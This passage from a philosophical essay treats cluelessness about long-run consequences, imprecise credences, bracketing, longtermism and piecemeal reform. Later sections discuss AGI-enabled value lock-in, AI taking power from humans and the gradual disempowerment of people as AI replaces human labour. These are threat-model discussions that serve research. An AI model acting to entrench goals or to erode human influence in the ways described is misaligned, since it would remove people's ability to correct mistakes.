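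Greaves's argument relies on a principle of indifference, which says that possibilities deserve equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle because it can contradict itself. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the probability that it is red is a half when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a tenth when they are ten different colours. Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle needs restrictions. Medical researchers also need some such assumption to work out from a trial how likely a drug is to help, and few people would give up on medical trials. Elinor Mason argued in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that nobody can defend the principle independently, but that practical rationality as a whole would collapse without it. If she is right, Lenman's objection affects everyone who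 plans ahead, not only consequentialists.

### Stories that don't match

Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have some reasons to expect one act to have systematically better long-run effects, other reasons to expect the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. The standard estimate of its effectiveness counts the young children whose deaths the nets prevent. But saving children also affects the size of the population. According to Mogensen, some studies find that parents respond to lower child mortality by having correspondingly fewer children, while others find that the fall in births only partly offsets the lives saved. A larger population could damage the environment or produce more inventions, and population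 axiologies differ on whether extra people are good in themselves. Foreign charities might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide healthcare.

Unlike the stories about the dictator, these arguments don't come in matching pairs. The case for thinking the world is overpopulated doesn't mirror the case for thinking it is underpopulated. No plausible principle assigns a probability of exactly one half to a claim whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

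*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the simple cases are also a problem. The line is probably not sharp. Someone who thought long enough about helping the old lady might find a systematic effect, such as encouraging onlookers to be kind. But it would be odd if finding one such effect made it unclear whether to help her.

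Greaves points out that decisions about going to war, choosing a degree or giving up caffeine have the same structure as the bednet case. Most people make such choices without much distress, so either worried donors are overreacting or her three conditions don't fully explain what troubles them.

### A range instead of a number

Suppose an act does 10 units of good now and has a long-run effect of either plus or minus a million units, while doing nothing has no effect. If p is the probability that the long-run effect is good, the act's expected value is 10 + 1,000,000p − 1,000,000(1 − p).

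| Probability of the good effect | Expected value of the act |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | −199,990 |
| 0.49 | −19,990 |
| 0.5 | +10 |
| 0.51 | +20,010 |
| 0.6 | +200,010 |

The present benefit changes the verdict only if p is between 0.499995 and 0.5. At 0.51, the act would be worth doing even without the benefit, and at 0.49 the act is much worse than doing nothing.

Now suppose the evidence shows only that p is between 0.4 and 0.6. An orthodox Bayesian would say a rational person should still settle on one number and act on it, and Greaves allows that this may be correct. But choosing 0.51 instead of 0.49 would then reverse the verdict, even though the evidence doesn't support one over the other. Many philosophers think it is more honest to have an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The act's expected value is then also a range, from about minus 200,000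 to plus 200,000.

Mogensen gives a qualified defence of the maximality rule, one of several rules for choosing with imprecise credences. The rule permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. In the example, it permits both acting and doing nothing.

Mogensen applies the maximality rule to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which saved a young child's life for about $4,500 on 2018 estimates, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. Bostrom has calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. On that figure, reducing the risk by one in 10¹⁶ is worth as much as saving one life. If we can't rule out, on the evidence, that funding bednets raises the risk of extinction by slightly more than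 granting wishes does, the maximality rule permits giving to Make-A-Wish. Mogensen doesn't recommend this, and he admits that he can't prove that a rational person's credences must be so spread out and that his argument rests largely on intuition.

Oddly, the rule also lets you turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose your credence in some event ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. One bet pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. A second bet pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet on its own has a negative expected value at one end of the range, so the rule lets you refuse the first and then the second.

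A more cautious rule compares the lowest expected value of each option. Under this rule, we should not act in the main example, since −199,990 is less than zero. But this assumes that doing nothing is safe. If doing nothing were the gamble and acting avoided it, the rule would favour acting. Mogensen thinks the rule is too pessimistic to be a general requirement of rationality.

Greaves doubts that calling both options permissible captures how such choices feel. Buridan's ass, standing between two equally good bales of hay, can pick one at random without regret. She tentatively suggests that when probabilities within the range favour different options, it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible. This may better explain why people find these choices uncomfortable, but they still have to choose.

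### What nobody has thought of

Assigning a range of probabilities still requires a list of what might happen. Many possible consequences are on nobody's list, a problem philosophers call "unawareness." An official in 1900 could not have assigned a probability to a cyberattack, because nobody had the concept.

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that ordinary expected value is unsuitable when people can't conceive of many of the relevant futures. He also distrusts hunches that one strategy is better overall, because he sees little reason to think they account for unknown factors accurately enough. He proposes a version of expected value that explicitly includes unknown possibilities, and concludes that the results are too imprecise to rank strategies by their total effects.

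One way to include possibilities nobody has thought of is to group them into a single "catch-all". If a policy has a 95% chance of turning out in a way its designers considered, with an average benefit of 100, and the catch-all has the other 5% and could be worth anything from −10,000 to +10,000, the policy's expected value lies between −405 and +595. If the catch-all's probability is only 0.5%, the range is about 50 to 150, and the policy is worth adopting. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), which DiGiovanni co-wrote, argues that unawareness supports using wide ranges because there is no principled way to decide how probable the catch-all is.

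Unknown effects need not cancel like the stories about the dictator. It would be reasonable to assume that they favour neither side if people knew nothing at all about them, but they may favour one, and discovering a single effect can reverse a judgement. For example, someone who had never thought of bioweapons would see research on dangerous pathogens purely as protection against pandemics.

A forum summary of the argument, also titled *Cluelessness*, stresses that it applies only to impartial altruism. A person may still have reasons to keep a promise or look after her children. Even within those limits, the argument has critics. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that no clear line separates problems people understand well enough to trust a best guess from problems they don't. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* accepts that unawareness is a serious problem, but recommends starting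 from the reasons for and against particular acts instead of an estimate of everyone's welfare. That may be good advice for someone deciding what to do, but it doesn't establish which act leads to the better total future.

### The record of long-range forecasts

How wide the ranges should be depends partly on how well people predict. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He later wrote that the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

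In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published a study of slower-moving questions, which should be easier to forecast. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. People can therefore have some foresight over 25 years, at least about things that rarely change.

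The Forecasting Research Institute asked about longer periods in a 2022 tournament with 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions, and 80 experts, most of them specialists in particular risks. The median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. When the institute scored the questions that had resolved by 2025, it found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups, so their short-range records don't show whom to believe about 2100. Both groups had also underestimated how fast AI would progress. The superforecasters expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but one did so in 2025.

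Choosing between acts is harder still, because it requires estimating what would happen with and without each act. A large programme might change the risk of extinction by one in a million, while the two groups' estimates of that risk differ by 50,000 times as much. An error that affected the estimates with and without the programme equally would cancel out, so a judge might know whether the programme raises or lowers the risk without knowing the overall risk. But she would have to learn this by understanding how the programme works, because no forecasting record could reveal such a small difference.

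### How long does an effect last?

Even an act with a known good effect may not matter for long. Christian Tarsney modelled this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Longtermism is roughly the view that our acts matter most for their effects on the far future. Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on a proven way to help people now with spending it to make humanity slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years. The benefit of survival can end early if a later event, such as another catastrophe that kills everyone, would have made the outcome the same either way.

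If the chance of such an event is r each year, the probability that the difference lasts at least t years is about e^(−rt), and on average it lasts 1/r years. This average is a hundred years if r is 1%, and a million years if r is one in a million.

On figures close to Tarsney's cautious ones, the money raises the probability of survival by 2 in 100 trillion, a surviving humanity enjoys 6 billion good years of life annually, and the alternative provides 10,000 good years now. The expected gain from the money is then 0.00012 good years annually, and that gain would have to last about 83 million years to match the alternative. This requires r to be below about one in 83 million.

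The result is very different if civilisation spreads through space at a constant speed, because the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. Expected value is then proportional to 1/r⁴, so halving r multiplies it by sixteen. In this version, Tarsney finds that the longtermist option has the higher expected value if r is below roughly one in ten thousand.

Uncertainty about r also helps the longtermist. Someone who is 99% confident that r is 1%, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is one in a million, should expect the difference to last about 10,100 years on average. Nearly all of that average comes from the possibility she thinks unlikely. Tarsney concludes that longtermism does well if we are willing to maximise expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Moral uncertainty raises the same worry about fanaticism.

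The model covers influence that fades and assumes the money makes survival more likely. If the money might instead make survival less likely, a longer-lasting effect widens the range in both directions.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that some acts avoid both problems. Extinction is permanent, and tracking large asteroids can give warning of a collision without any obvious way of making one more likely. On AI, they doubt that any reasonable range of credences includes one on which spending $100 to reduce the risk saves only 0.001 lives in expectation, though they admit that this is less clear for a range than for a single best estimate. For comparison, $100 of bednets saves about 0.02 young children's lives at the price above.

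Kollin and colleagues think this is far too confident. They accept that people may know which permanent states would be good or bad, but deny that this shows which acts lead to them. They cite Simon Friederich's examples of efforts to reduce risk that could backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and publicising catastrophic risks could give ideas to people who want to cause harm. If such effects are serious possibilities, the range of expected values might include negative numbers, which would matter more than whether it includes 0.001. A negative value seems much less plausible for tracking asteroids than for most work on AI.

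David Thorstad accepts that a few acts, such as tracking asteroids, can have large expected long-run benefits, but doubts that many others do. In *The Scope of Longtermism*, he suggests that most long-run effects shrink quickly or nearly cancel out in expectation, and that people may be unaware of the few options that would do best.

He has another argument that applies even when an act is certain to reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose each century humanity survives has value v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Now suppose we reduce the risk in this century alone by a tenth.

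| Risk in every century | Value of the future | Value after reducing this century's risk by a tenth | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 4.1v | 0.1v |
| 2% | 49v | 49.1v | 0.1v |

The gain is the same in both rows, and removing this century's risk completely would be worth only v. If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, humanity will probably not survive long enough to have the enormous future that makes survival so valuable. The case for an astronomical benefit therefore also assumes that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Advanced AI might bring this about, but that is another long-range prediction.

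### Rules that ignore the long run

If nobody can estimate an act's long-run effects, it may be better to leave them out of the decision. Thorstad and Mogensen have defended doing this for everyday choices. Whether a person sleeps in or gets up early affects whom she meets, and so eventually who is born. She would not have time to consider even a handful of these possibilities, and if she tried, she might be unable to decide at all.

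Thorstad and Mogensen distinguish substantive rationality, which concerns the act chosen, from procedural rationality, which concerns how a person chooses it. A heuristic is a simple rule for making decisions, such as picking the option with the better effects over the next week. They argue that using a heuristic can be procedurally rational even if it ignores the effects that matter most.

Ignoring information can be rational, depending on the problem. It makes sense if considering the information would take more effort than the improvement is worth, or if the information is so unreliable that using it makes decisions worse. Statisticians have found that a simple rule can predict better than a complicated model, because the complicated model treats accidents in past data as patterns.

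Lenman anticipated something like this defence. According to the MIT handout, he argued that consequentialists can justify a decision procedure only by its actual consequences, which are as hard to know as those of any single act. Procedural rationality avoids this objection if a procedure can be reasonable without anyone knowing that it produces the best results, much as a doctor can reasonably choose a treatment that fails. But this only shows that the person who follows the procedure is not at fault. It doesn't show whether the future will be better as a result.

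### Setting aside what nobody can judge

One reply to Lenman in the MIT handout is that saving someone matters just as much when the act may also affect many other people. Kollin and colleagues develop a similar thought into a precise rule called bracketing. They illustrate it with a simplified version of Mogensen's choice between charities.

| | Child at risk of malaria | Child who wants a wish | Future, if resources run out | Future, if they don't |
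|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

The probability that resources run out is 0.3 after the wish, and somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8 after the bednets. The wish has an expected value of 6, while the value of the bednets ranges from −60 to 15, so neither is better at every probability. The first version of the rule, bottom-up bracketing, works as follows:

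1. Compare the options separately for each beneficiary, treating the future as one of them. Bednets are better for the first child and the wish is better for the second, but for the future the answer depends on which probability we use.
2. Set aside every beneficiary for whom the answer is unclear, which here means the future.
3. Add up the expected values for the rest. Bednets win by 10 to 1.

This matches what most people would say, but the same steps can lead to a much worse choice. Suppose option A gives 1 unit to Ann and 10 units to either Ben or Cat, while option B gives 20 units to whichever of Ben and Cat would not benefit from A. Nobody has any idea which of them would benefit from A. B always produces 20 units, and A always produces 11. But it is unclear which option is better for Ben or which is better for Cat, so under bottom-up bracketing we ignore both of them and choose A because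 it is better for Ann.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which starts from the largest groups for which the options have a clear ranking. It favours an option if it is at least as good for all of those groups and better for at least one. Ann, Ben and Cat together form such a group, so B wins. In the charity example, the largest such group is the two children, so bednets still win. If the largest groups favour different options, the rule gives no verdict. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* defends the first version because it is centred on persons, but accepting 11 units when 20 were certain seems too great a loss.

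Both versions can also rank options in a circle. In the next example, nobody has any idea how probable the two states are, and each cell lists Ann's welfare first and Ben's second.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| B | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| C | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

Whether A or B is better for Ben depends on the state, so we set his interests aside and rank A above B because A is better for Ann. We rank B above C for the same reason. But C is better than A for Ben in both states, and he gains more than Ann loses, so we rank C above A. These rankings form a cycle, so someone who followed them could lose out to a money pump.

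Kollin and colleagues respond that bracketing ranks options for choice and need not rank outcomes as better or worse. For a series of choices, they first discard any plan that includes a step clearly worse in expected value, then apply bracketing to the rest, which prevents the losses. They concede that the method may not always recommend gathering information when it should. This is a serious weakness because the rule is meant for people who lack information.

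Brian Hedden raises a more basic objection to principles like this. A small benefit to a child would break the tie between two options that were exactly equally good for the future, but being unable to tell which option is better doesn't make them equally good. In the example with the million units, the 10 units of present good remain tiny compared with what might be at stake. Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden assumes a particular view of how reasons combine, which is what they are disputing. That is true, but their own view also rests mainly on the intuition that bednets are the better choice.

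### How to divide the effects

The verdict can also depend on how we group the effects. Suppose an act gives 10 units to people alive now, certainly takes 50 from people in the next century, and either adds or removes 1,000 in later centuries. If we count the whole future as one beneficiary, we can't tell whether it gains or loses, so we set it aside and the act is worth doing. If we count each century separately, we set aside only the later ones, and the act is 40 units worse than doing nothing.

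Kollin and colleagues consider several ways to divide up an act's effects. Dividing them by person is natural, but acts that shape the long run also change who exists, and it is hard to say what an act does for someone who would never have been born without it. Kollin and colleagues also suggest dividing by short episodes within lives, or by regions of space and time, which exist no matter who lives in them.

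Small enough units would solve the problem with centuries, but we would still have to choose between dividing by person and dividing by place. Suppose an act raises a woman's welfare from 10 to 12 and moves her from one town to another, but nobody knows which town she would otherwise live in. She gains 2 if we divide by person, but if we divide by town, each town might gain 12 or lose 10, so bottom-up bracketing sets both aside. Top-down bracketing does better because the two towns together gain 2 for certain.

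Separability doesn't have this problem, because the order in which we add up the differences doesn't matter. It lets a judge ignore lives that are the same in both outcomes, whereas bracketing ignores lives that may differ enormously, merely because nobody knows how they differ.

### From bednets to AI policy

Thorstad and Mogensen's defence of simple rules is much weaker for decisions about advanced AI than for everyday decisions such as getting up in the morning. A government can have experts work on a treaty for years, so saving effort is a poor reason to ignore the long run. The other condition may still hold, because long-range forecasts about AI could be so unreliable that using them makes decisions no better. But people usually learn that a simple rule works by using it many times and checking the results. They can do this for some routine decisions about AI, such as how to test a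 new system, but not for a decision that permanently determines who controls the most powerful systems.

Bracketing doesn't depend on low stakes or repeated choices, so it could apply to AI policy as it stands. Kollin and colleagues think it generally favours helping people in the near term, since we usually know more about near-term effects. But AI may greatly affect people who are already alive, so some of its uncertain effects are near-term.

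Suppose a safety law would reduce the welfare of everyone alive by 1 unit this year, and that the rest of each person's life is worth 1,000 units. If the law were certain to lower the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point, each person would gain 10 units in expectation and lose 1, so bracketing would favour the law even if we set all later generations aside.

Now suppose the law might instead push development into secret programmes, so that it could raise or lower the risk by up to one percentage point. Each person's expected result then ranges from −11 to +9. If we bracket by person, we have to set everyone aside and can reach no verdict. If we bracket by year of life, we set aside the unclear later effects and reject the law because this year's cost is certain. People who agree about every fact could therefore reach different conclusions about the law because they divide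 lives differently.

Bracketing also gives little guidance when two options differ only in the long run. In the earlier example, two treaties on space settlement have identical effects for fifty years and then lead to different civilisations. If nobody can tell which civilisation would be better for anyone, bracketing sets aside the only difference between the treaties and leaves a government with no reason to sign one instead of the other.

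## Is it enough to solve one problem at a time?

A government that can't tell which treaty leads to the better civilisation can still see that some of its citizens are ill, poor or in danger. It could deal with the worst of these problems, watch what happens, and decide what to do next. If this works well enough, nobody ever has to rank total futures.

### The case for small steps

Karl Popper gave the best-known defence of this approach in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). His utopian engineer first works out what the ideal society would be like, then chooses policies that lead to it. His piecemeal engineer looks for the greatest and most urgent evils and tries to remove them, whether or not she has an ideal in mind. Her reforms can still be large. Popper's examples include health insurance, unemployment insurance and measures against economic depressions.

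Popper thought people could agree on existing evils more easily than on an ideal. A reform of one institution does limited damage if it fails, and is fairly easy to adjust. Someone who rebuilds a whole society changes so many things at once that she can't tell which change caused which result. She needs a strong central government, which tends to silence the complaints that would reveal her mistakes. The work takes so long that her successors may abandon her ideal, and then people will have made sacrifices for nothing.

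The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar view by considering how officials work. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he argued that nobody can list every value, policy and consequence before choosing. Officials instead make what he called successive limited comparisons. They consider a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, compare them only where they differ, and expect to return to the problem later. They miss many consequences, but Lindblom expected other agencies and interest groups to notice most of those.

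His method doesn't require shared values either. He noted that liberals and conservatives in Congress agreed to extend old-age insurance, although the liberals wanted stronger federal welfare programmes and the conservatives wanted to reduce unions' demands for private pensions.

Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can compare two societies without knowing the ideal one, just as they can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Ranking options by how closely they resemble the ideal can even mislead. Someone who prefers red wine to white may still prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red.

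Sen seems right that we can compare options without an ideal, but we still need some way of ranking them. Ending a famine is clearly better than letting it continue. A law that limits the number of digital minds is harder to compare with one that lets owners copy them freely, because the total and average views may rank the results differently. A series of comparisons can also lead to an unwelcome conclusion even if each one seems sound, as in the chain from 1,000 excellent lives to a million mediocre ones, where every step looked like an improvement.

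### Finding out what is worth wanting

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, a 2026 critique of MacAskill's Saturation View, makes the more radical argument that nobody can know what the best society would be like until people have tried living in different ways. It agrees with MacAskill that a varied future is better than a uniform one, but treats variety mainly as how people discover what is valuable.

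The critique draws on *On Liberty*, in which John Stuart Mill argued that people differ in what makes them flourish and that nobody can tell in advance which way of life will suit them. People gradually learn this in a society that permits "experiments in living". What they learn is scattered among traders, artisans, families and others, who each know something about their own circumstances that nobody else does. On this view, a formula for ranking futures replaces that experience with the intuitions of a few theorists. The critique also quotes Popper's argument that, if knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

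Popper aimed that argument at people who claimed to predict the course of history. An axiology ranks outcomes without predicting them, so the argument can't show that MacAskill's ranking is wrong. It is a stronger objection to using the ranking to design a future, because the designer would have to describe lives nobody has tried yet.

Cosmos Institute also accepts that some futures are much better than others. When a reader asked whether the alternative was to stop theorising, the Cosmos Institute author said no, and that the objection was to putting one's preferences into a formula and then presenting the results as if one had derived them. The author credits MacAskill with being open about his choices. The two sides may disagree less about policy than about theory, since MacAskill thinks committing to one vision of the future today would be "a great mistake". He would rather aim for viatopia,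 an intermediate state from which society could find its way to a near-best future.

Mill's experiments are informative partly because people who dislike a way of life can complain or leave. If designers can make digital minds that enjoy whatever they do, their contentment will be poor evidence that the minds' way of life is good.

### What trial and error needs

Suppose a town closes a street to cars. Shopkeepers soon see their sales fall, they complain to councillors who want to be re-elected, and the council reopens the street. The town corrected its mistake because the error was visible, feedback reached people with the power and motive to respond, and the decision was reversible. If any of these conditions fails, a bad reform can last.

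Yehezkel Dror, a critic of Lindblom, argued in 1964 that small adjustments work only if existing policies are already fairly satisfactory and neither the problems nor the means of solving them change too quickly. This seems a serious difficulty for AI policy, because a government facing the first systems that can replace most of its officials has no earlier policy on such systems to adjust.

### The nearest peak

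Even where all these conditions hold, small improvements may not lead to the best society. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus pictures possible societies as a landscape, with similar societies close together and the more just ones higher up. If there is one smooth peak, people can reach it by always walking uphill, without knowing where it is. If height varies at random from one society to the next, getting closer to the ideal achieves nothing. Knowing the ideal is most useful between these extremes, where there are several peaks and a society could climb the wrong one.

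Here is a row of six neighbouring arrangements with their values:

| Arrangement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

A society that starts at the first arrangement and accepts only improvements moves from 5 to 6 to 7 and then stops, because the next step would take it down to 4. It doesn't reach 9 this way, and if the arrangement worth 7 becomes permanent, it can't reach 9 later either.

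People in that society may not know the 9 exists. Gaus thinks we understand societies much like our own far better than distant ones, so we often have to choose between a fairly sure improvement nearby and a distant ideal we understand poorly. The "tyranny" of his title is that people who insist on the ideal may have to give up large and certain gains for a goal they have probably misjudged. He prefers an open society in which groups with different ideals explore different possibilities and learn from one another.

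Whether the society should explore depends heavily on whether it can go back. Suppose its current arrangement is worth 7 a year, it has a century left, and it can move one step each year. The last arrangement is worth either 9 or 2 a year, and nobody can tell which before the society reaches it.

| What happens | Total over the century |
|---|---|
| Stay at 7 | 700 |
| Go, find 9 and stay | 889 |
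| Go, find 2 and walk back to 7 | 681 |
| Go, find 2 and be unable to leave | 203 |

If the society can return, going has the higher expected value when the chance of finding 9 is above about 9%. If it can't, the chance has to be above about 72%. Reversibility therefore helps ambitious reformers as well as cautious ones. Popper's warning about rebuilding whole societies is most convincing when failure would be permanent.

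### When a society can stop changing

Rulers have often wanted to make their arrangements permanent, but they died, lost wars or faced revolts. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these obstacles. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It defines lock-in as the point when the long-run outcome for some feature of the future goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. This includes a system that its ruler could change but almost certainly never will.

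Their argument has three parts:

1. An institution could preserve its goals exactly. It could store them in AI minds that know how to apply them to new cases, and keep many copies. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that most copies are corrupt is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five.
2. The institution could stay faithful to those goals. AI systems would do the work that now depends on officials and soldiers with aims of their own. Before a major decision, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original system, whose values have had no chance to drift.
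3. If the institution already had uncontested military and economic power, it could prevent rivals from arming and could survive almost any natural disaster.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue any of a wide variety of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They are least sure about the second part because they can't rule out every source of drift. They also admit that if careful moral reflection eventually led everyone to similar values, only institutions that banned such reflection could preserve whatever values they liked.

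The historical evidence is mixed too. Bryan Caplan argues that leaders' deaths were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years.

An institution that is only temporary at first can still lead to lock-in. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably hold power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then uses those to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government can last indefinitely only if its risk of losing power falls quickly enough. If that risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the government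 has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods and will almost certainly fall eventually.

MacAskill replies to people who think the effects of present actions will fade over time unless they cause or prevent extinction. He expects developments this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or AI taking power from humans. He also argues that extinction is less special than it seems. If humans died out, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation on Earth, and if none did, aliens might eventually settle this part of space. By his rough estimate, preventing human extinction changes the chance that any civilisation exists in this part of space by about a quarter as much as people usually assume.

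*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that present events could have lasting effects that depend on which path history takes, but objects that MacAskill offers no evidence that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good. This is a fair criticism of trying to steer the future towards particular values. It gives less support to piecemeal reform, because reformers cannot correct a permanent mistake, whether or not anyone predicted it.

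Others doubt that change would stop. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, finds lock-in plausible but calls it one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. A critic on Robin Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*, had pointed out that a government with total control at home might still face attack from abroad. Karnofsky replies that one country might win a decisive lead, that the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or that settlements in space might be easy to defend.

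He adds that if competition does continue, its results could also be predictable, because it might fill the galaxy with beings that do little except work and fight for resources. A society could still change its policies, but reforms that made it less competitive might not survive.

Lock-in could also protect trial and error. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to have an institution that only a few approved processes can change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This would preserve the means of correcting mistakes, but someone would have to choose those processes well the first time. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson's review of an earlier book by MacAskill, disputes his account of lock-in but endorses his call for more experiments with policies and institutions.

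### Sensible steps that add up badly

A society could also lose the ability to correct its mistakes without anyone intending it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. As AI systems take over this work, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil-rich states that can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on their citizens' taxes.

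Every step may be reasonable for whoever takes it. A firm that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human commanders may fall behind its rivals. Society can drift away from what people want even while each AI system does what its owner asked.

Suppose each reform in a series raises incomes by 5% and transfers a tenth of people's remaining influence to AI systems. After twenty reforms, incomes are about 2.7 times as high, but people have only 12% of the influence they started with. Officials using Lindblom's method might approve every reform, since they compare each policy only with the one before. By the time people object to the overall result, they may have too little influence left to reverse it.

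Lindblom would expect other institutions to notice the problem and push back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this may only shift the burden. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people become more dependent on a government that has less need of them. Culture could also drift. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* praises Kulveit and colleagues' observation that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint will disappear if human labour becomes obsolete.

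Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that reduces it. People notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means, and organise. Jedlička borrows Alex Roland's image, from *War and Technology*, of a new technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. He expects movements for and against AI, and different rates of adoption in different countries. Serious conflict might even start before very advanced AI exists, because people act on what they expect, as they do when a rumour causes a bank run.

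This is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies to spend some of their growing wealth on influencing public opinion and policy, and they worry that governments could use AI to predict and suppress protests. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a reply to critics, Kulveit grants that states can regulate economies and that culture can influence states. He objects that people rely on each system to correct the others while all of them depend less and less on humans.

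The timing of resistance therefore matters a lot. A strike is a serious threat while employers need workers, and a much weaker one once they don't. The conflicts Jedlička describes might provide the feedback that piecemeal reform needs if they come early enough, but a violent conflict could also destroy the institutions that would make the corrections.

### One flaw among many

How much a society loses by stopping at the wrong peak depends on how much higher the others are. In the row of six arrangements, the society that stops at 7 has most of the value of the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a real society could lose nearly all of the value.

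They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely at any one time, with an unspoiled Earth and very little suffering. Even this future might be far too small, ban the most valuable experiences, or rest on a mistaken idea of what makes a life good. They point out that most people in history lived amid moral catastrophes, such as slavery and the subjugation of women, that often weren't obviously wrong even to the victims.

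Their explanation is that the value of a future may be the product of many factors, so a very low score on one makes the total very low. The table compares multiplying five factors, each scored from 0 to 1, with averaging them.

| Scores | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Four at 0.9 and one at 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.07 |

In a toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill draw a future's score on each factor at random and multiply the scores to get its value. With five factors, a future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48, but one at the 75th percentile has only 0.034. Only 1.5% of futures are at least half as valuable as the one at the 99.9th percentile. If value were the average of the scores instead, about 69% would be. The model shows how much the result depends on multiplying, but it isn't evidence that multiplying is correct.

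Some theories of value do support the conclusion. On the total view, when everyone is equally well off, value is the product of the number of lives and the welfare of each. Twenty billion galaxies may be within reach, so an excellent civilisation confined to ours would achieve about one twenty-billionth of the possible value. Even a civilisation in every reachable galaxy could fall far short if it didn't create the kinds of lives that produce the most welfare from its resources. Critical-level views have the same structure.

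Whether a limit on how good things can get makes success easier depends on how the view applies it.

| View | Are near-best futures rare? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total and critical-level | Yes | Value keeps growing in proportion to resources, and some uses of them are far better than others. |
| Limit on the value of the whole universe | Yes, if the universe already contains a great deal of value | Humanity adds only a tiny share, so its contribution still grows almost in proportion. |
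| Limit on humanity's contribution, with good and bad counted separately | Yes | In a vast civilisation, even a tiny proportion of bad things adds up to a great loss. |
| Low limit on humanity's contribution, after subtracting bad from good | Probably not | Many futures have enough good left over to come close to the limit. |

The last two rows can give different answers in simple cases. Suppose x units of good or bad count for x/(x + 1), as in the nine-cell model. One future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 of good and none of bad. If we count good and bad separately, the first is worth 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the second 0.83, so the second is better. If we subtract first, the first future has 9 units left and is worth 0.90, while the second is still worth 0.83, so the first is better.

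Moorhouse and MacAskill find the last kind of view implausible. It implies that if a million galaxies of happiness and a million of suffering cancelled out exactly, adding one small utopia around a single star could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

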